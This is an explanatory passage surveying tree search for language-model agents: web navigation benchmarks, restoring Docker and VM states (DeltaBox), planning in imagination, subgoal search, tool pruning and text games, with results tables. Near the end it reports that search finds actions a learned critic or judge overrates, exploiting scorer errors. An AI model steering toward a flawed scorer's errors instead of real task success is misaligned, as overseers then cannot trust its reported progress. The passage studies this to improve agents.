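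1. It goes to the page with the highest priority.
2. GPT-4o judges 20 times whether the task is complete (1), on the way to completion (0.5) or failing (0). The average is the page's value.
3. If the value passes a threshold, or the search has examined 20 pages, it stops and returns to the best page found.
4. Otherwise, the agent suggests 20 next actions. The search carries out the five most common ones and adds the resulting pages to the list.

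For example, two judgments of "complete", 12 of "on the way" and six of "failing" give a value of (2 + 12 × 0.5)/20, or 0.4. The search uses this value as the priority of the new pages until it examines them, because scoring them all immediately would require more backtracking. It looks at most five actions ahead.

| Benchmark | Language model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 910 tasks | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
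| VisualWebArena, 910 tasks | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena, 812 tasks | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena, 812 tasks | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, GPT-4o solved 24.5% without search, 32.0% with a limit of five pages and 37.0% with a limit of 20. Koh and colleagues also tried best-of-N with the same scores, and its success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. The 20-page search solved more tasks but used more computation.

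Backtracking was slow. A browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed, so the program reset the whole site and repeated every action that led to the page it was returning to. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared running times on VisualWebArena. An agent without search took 68 to 88 seconds per task on average, depending on the site, while tree search took 12 to 16 minutes.

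A real website usually can't be reset. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise actions that can't be undone, such as placing an order, and keeping the search from taking them. But many tasks end with such an action, so the search could explore only the steps before it.

Even at the time, other methods improved web agents more than search did. The highest WebArena score that Koh and colleagues list is 45.7%, for a version of AgentOccam, which uses no tree search. Much of its advantage comes from presenting web pages to the language model in a better form. Koh and colleagues point out that such improvements could be combined with search.

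### Environments that cannot branch

Software seems easier to restore than a website, because the agent works on a computer that the researchers control. Restoring it is harder than it looks. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) call an environment non-serializable if it isn't restorable, so that each action changes the only copy of its state, perhaps permanently. This rules out three things that MCTS needs:

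- **Rollback:** the agent can't undo an action.
- **Copying:** it can't make a second copy of the current state.
- **Branching:** it can't try two different actions from the same state.

Their main example is the Docker container, an isolated workspace in which many coding agents run. Copying its files is fairly easy, but its state also includes every running program and that program's memory. An agent may have started a web server, a database and a long series of tests. A tool called CRIU can save running programs, but it doesn't reliably preserve memory that several programs share or the channels they use to communicate. Restored programs may also get new identification numbers, so a program that started another one can lose track of it.

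The alternative is to start a new container and repeat all the earlier actions, as Koh and colleagues did with websites. This can mean compiling the software and running its tests again. The result may also differ, because programs depend on the current time, random numbers, outside services and the order in which the computer runs them. If each repeated action had a 99% chance of producing the same result, a series of 30 would reach the intended state about 74% of the time (0.99^30).

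### Two substitutes for tree search

Zainullina and colleagues tested two methods that never go back to an earlier step in an attempt. Both use a critic, a language model trained to predict whether the attempt will succeed if the agent takes a given action.

In one-step lookahead, the agent writes several possible actions, typically four, and the critic scores them. The agent carries out only the highest-scoring one, so it never needs to undo anything. In trajectory selection, which is best-of-N, the agent makes several complete attempts, each in a new container, and the critic chooses among them.

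The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. Rewards are sparse because an attempt earns 1 if it solves the problem and 0 otherwise. To get enough successes for training, the researchers repeatedly ran an agent on 6,500 other problems and retrained it on the successful attempts. They then trained the critic on 80,000 successful and failed attempts.

The table shows results on 50 of the benchmark's problems. Trajectory selection used ten attempts with the trained agent, which was based on Qwen2.5-72B, and five with GPT-4o.

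| Method | Trained agent | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| One-step lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Trajectory selection | 37.6% | 34.0% |
| Both | 44.1% | 40.0% |

On the full benchmark, the trained agent solved 40.8% of the problems using eight candidate actions per step and 15 complete attempts. This was a record in 2025 for models with downloadable weights, but leading coding agents now solve most of these problems in a single attempt, without a tree search.

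The critic also had to value steps that earn no immediate reward. When its training discounted later rewards more heavily, the agent finished sooner but solved fewer problems. It tended to skip useful steps such as reproducing the bug or running tests.

### Saving and restoring software faster

Since then, several groups have tried to make software environments restorable. E2B and CubeSandbox run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire memory and disk can be saved. Saving the whole machine avoids many of the problems with saving individual programs, but each save or restore takes roughly half a second to a second.

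In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) recorded an MCTS-based coding agent and found that an average step changed about 12% of the memory in use and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. To save the files, it freezes the layer the agent has been writing to and puts an empty layer on top. To save the running agent, it makes a frozen copy that shares unchanged memory with the original. It restores a state by switching back to the earlier file layer and starting a new copy of the frozen agent.

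Files and memory have to return to the same moment. If only the files go back, the running program's memory may still refer to a file that no longer exists. DeltaBox therefore restores the files before letting the program continue.

The table shows average times for saving and restoring states in searches on SWE-bench problems.

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files and replaying actions | 0.31 s, once per search | 14.2 s |
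| Firecracker virtual machine, changes only | 0.65 s | 2.57 s |
| CRIU and copied files | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

A search with 30 iterations restored a state about 28 times. This would take more than six minutes by replay and about 0.05 seconds with DeltaBox. DeltaBox also saves states while the agent waits for the language model, so the agent doesn't have to stop for this. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B, 46.3% with CubeSandbox and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

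These measurements come from replaying recorded searches, so they show that search can run faster, not that it solves more problems. Agents with several programs running at once also depend on CRIU, which DeltaBox otherwise uses only as a slower backup (about 9 milliseconds per restore). Dong and colleagues report 61 correctness checks, but these cover the file system, so they provide less evidence about complicated sets of running programs.

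Fast copying also helps methods that don't search a tree. Reinforcement learning on complete attempts often starts many copies of one environment, and DeltaBox could make up to 64 copies in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. Dong and colleagues estimate that GPUs would then be busy for 95–97% of a training step, compared with 66–67% for E2B and 47–57% for CubeSandbox.

For software that runs entirely inside such a system, restoring a state is no longer a serious obstacle to tree search. Most of the remaining time goes to the language model and to the actions themselves, such as running tests. But restoring a snapshot doesn't undo anything outside the system, such as a sent email or an order placed on someone else's server.

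### Searching in imagination

If an agent can't undo an action, it can try to predict the result before acting. Gu and colleagues built WebDreamer, which uses a language model as its learned model of the web. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and discards those that seem irrelevant. GPT-4o then describes in words how each remaining action would change the page, and scores the predicted result on the same three-point scale Koh and colleagues used. The agent carries out the action with the best average score, looks at the real page and starts again.

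WebDreamer can plan on live websites, where Koh and colleagues' search can't reset the site. Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on two live-website benchmarks, Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live.

| Method | VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks | Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree search on real pages | 26.2% | – | – |

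WebDreamer took three to four minutes per task on VisualWebArena, about a quarter of the time tree search took. The test sets are small, and the gain on Mind2Web-Live is five tasks, but all three results are gains. On a set of shopping tasks, scoring the actions without first predicting their effects helped much less, so the predictions were useful.

These results come from looking only one action ahead. Looking two or three ahead reduced the gain. The language model tended to propose convenient next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every option began to look as if it would succeed. A search that relies on such predictions can't tell which paths to the goal are real.

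Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, to make the predictions, using 3.1 million examples of a page before and after an action. A program collected these by clicking and typing more or less at random on ordinary websites. Dreamer-7B did nearly as well as GPT-4o on the two live benchmarks. Learning how pages respond therefore didn't require successful attempts at the test tasks, although GPT-4o still had to judge which predicted results were good.

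Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, built a full MCTS in imagination for agents that use software tools. One language model plays three roles. A planner proposes the next tool, a simulator predicts what the tool would return, and a critic scores the choice. The search passes back the reward

R = α·R_base + (1 − α)·ρ,

where R_base is a basic check that the action is valid, ρ is the critic's score, and α is 0.5. Every new node therefore gets a reward, although the task itself gives none until the plan is complete.

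With 50 iterations per task, SPIRAL raised DeepSeek-V2.5's accuracy on a set of everyday tool-use tasks from about 67% to 91%. The stronger Llama 3.3 70B improved only from 95% to 98%, because it already solved nearly all the tasks. The simulator never ran the tools during the search, so these results don't show how well the plans would work if real tools returned unexpected results.

### Searching over subgoals

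Another way to reduce the computation that search needs is to make each step larger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLAN-MCTS*, point out that few of the many possible actions on a web page lead to meaningful progress. If each page has 40 links and buttons, two of them useful, and a task takes five steps, random clicking would choose a useful action at every step in one attempt out of 3.2 million (20^5).

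A language model chooses far better than this, but it can still waste much of a small search budget on scrolling and irrelevant links. PLAN-MCTS therefore searches over subgoals, such as "filter the results by price". A second part of the agent works out the clicks needed for each one. The reward for a subgoal is

R = r_micro · r_macro.

The first factor is 1 if the agent completed the subgoal and 0 if it didn't. The second is a language model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of progress on the whole task. Completing an irrelevant subgoal therefore scores low. If the agent fails to complete a subgoal, the language model rewrites it before the search abandons that path.

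Using GPT-4o, PLAN-MCTS solved 39.2% of WebArena tasks, compared with 37.2% for WebPilot, another agent that uses MCTS, and 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search. Searching over subgoals therefore clearly improved on their search over single actions, but AgentOccam, which does not search, did better still with the slightly older GPT-4 Turbo.

*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids backtracking by dividing a task into a tree of subgoals and giving each one to a separate language-model agent. The agents do household tasks in simulation. A real robot could not undo some of the actions involved, such as slicing an apple. For example, an agent told to bring a pudding to the coffee table might first look in the kitchen. If that fails, a fallback rule sends it to the living room without returning the house to its earlier state.

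ReAcTree completed 61% of the tasks in one set with Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with 31% for ReAct. It also stores the locations of objects it has seen and examples from earlier tasks, so the tree isn't the only difference between the two methods. It doesn't compare several possible futures, and Choi and colleagues describe it as a replacement for search. It works best when a failed attempt does no harm, such as looking for a pudding in the kitchen and not finding it.

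### Pruning before and after an action

In *ToolTree*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) keep the search over single actions but try to carry out fewer of them. Before ToolTree runs a tool, a language model scores how useful the call is likely to be. ToolTree drops calls with low scores and, for the rest, multiplies the UCT exploration bonus by the score. After the tool runs, the model scores the actual result. ToolTree uses this second score to update the averages in the tree, and stops searching from that result if the score is too low.

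Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on GTA, a benchmark with 14 tools, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Full ToolTree | 76.4% | 18,200 |
| No pruning | 74.6% | 24,100 |
| No score before running a tool | 71.8% | 21,100 |
| No score after running a tool | 68.9% | 22,900 |
| Neither score | 66.7% | 24,300 |

Pruning mainly saved computation, and most of the accuracy came from the scores. The score based on the real result mattered more than the prediction, another sign that an agent learns a lot by running an action. ToolTree beat LATS by only about two points on GTA's combined measure (67.0 against 64.8).

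### When a language model's score replaces the reward

Because the task gives no reward until the end, almost all of these methods use a language model to score each unfinished attempt, and these scores guide the search. In LATS, removing the model's scores lowered accuracy on HotPotQA from 63% to 37%, close to the 38% that repeated ReAct attempts achieved. Replacing MCTS with a simpler depth-first search lowered it to 42%, so most of the gain over repeated ReAct attempts depended on having both the scores and MCTS.

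The scores are often wrong. Koh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's scores with others, including the benchmark's true reward, on the 200-task subset.

| Source of the scores | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a weaker model, 20 judgments | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 judgments | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgments | 37.0% |
| True reward | 43.5% |

The true reward stays at 0 until the task is complete, so it gives the search no guidance along the way. The search still did best with this reward because it always shows correctly whether the task is complete. GPT-4o's errors therefore hurt the search more than its partial credit helped. But even with the true reward, the search failed on 56.5% of the tasks. It never reached a state that earned the reward within its limits on those tasks, so a better judge of finished attempts couldn't have helped.

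The judges that grade such experiments also make mistakes. The automatic judge for Online-Mind2Web agrees with people about 85% of the time. In one ToolTree example, the agent had to convert 343 kilometres on a road sign into miles. It answered 213.75, and the language model judge scored this answer 0.9. The correct figure is 213.1, so the judge missed the error unless 213.75 is a misprint.

Search also tends to find actions that a scorer rates too highly, as it does in written reasoning. Zainullina and colleagues found that one-step lookahead raised the critic's average scores for attempts that failed. Considering more than eight actions per step brought no further gain, probably because the critic could no longer tell which was best. They suggest retraining the critic on the misleading attempts that search finds. AlphaZero's training similarly uses each game's true result to correct the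 value network.

### Rare rewards in text games

Text adventure games test the same idea in an environment that a program can restore exactly. In *Zork I*, a player types commands such as "open trapdoor" and reads what happens. Completing the game takes more than 300 steps even with the best play, and most steps earn no points. At each step, the player has an average of more than 14 valid commands.

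*Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2025) describes a misleading reward early in *Zork I*. Opening the trapdoor earns a large immediate reward but then leads to the player's death. To get further, the player must first do things that earn no immediate reward, such as picking up a lantern. This resembles the D-chain, in which early rewards lead the search away from a better one.

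The program uses GPT-3.5's probabilities as the prior in PUCT. The model has learned from ordinary text that a lantern is useful in the dark, so it can give a high probability to an action that has never earned a reward. When a simulation ends in the player's death, the model writes a short comment on what went wrong. Later simulations from the same position include up to three of these comments in the prompt, which changes the prior. For example, if the player keeps dying below the trapdoor, the model can lower the probability of opening it.

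The program also starts with a shallow search and, if the best action has a value of 0, searches again at a greater depth, up to a limit. With a good prior, the deeper search can follow a few sensible plans far enough to reach the next points. It would help little with an even prior, because each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by about 14.

Shi and colleagues tested the program on nine games. In several, it scored higher in its first round of planning than earlier methods that alternated between search and training over many rounds. The language model made up for the lack of early rewards by supplying knowledge that AlphaZero would have had to learn from play. This is less likely to work when success depends on information missing from the model's training data, such as the code to a particular lock.

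### When each step takes an hour

Feedback is slowest for agents that try to improve machine-learning programs, and this delay is the main limit on their search. Each node in the search is a version of the code, and evaluating it means training a model and measuring its accuracy, which can take minutes or hours. Restoring an earlier version is easy because it is only a file, and the reward isn't usually rare, since every run that finishes gives a score.

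If each experiment takes an hour, an agent running one at a time can evaluate 24 versions in a day, far fewer than the 800 simulations AlphaZero ran for a single move. Most versions then get only one visit, so UCT has little more information to use than a simple rule that always builds on the best version so far.

The quality of the proposed changes probably matters more in this situation than the search rule. If each change has a 5% chance of being a real improvement, an agent that runs 24 experiments in a day has a 71% chance of finding at least one. If a better language model raised the chance per change to 10%, the agent's chance would rise to 92%, about the same as if it ran experiments for a second day at 5%.
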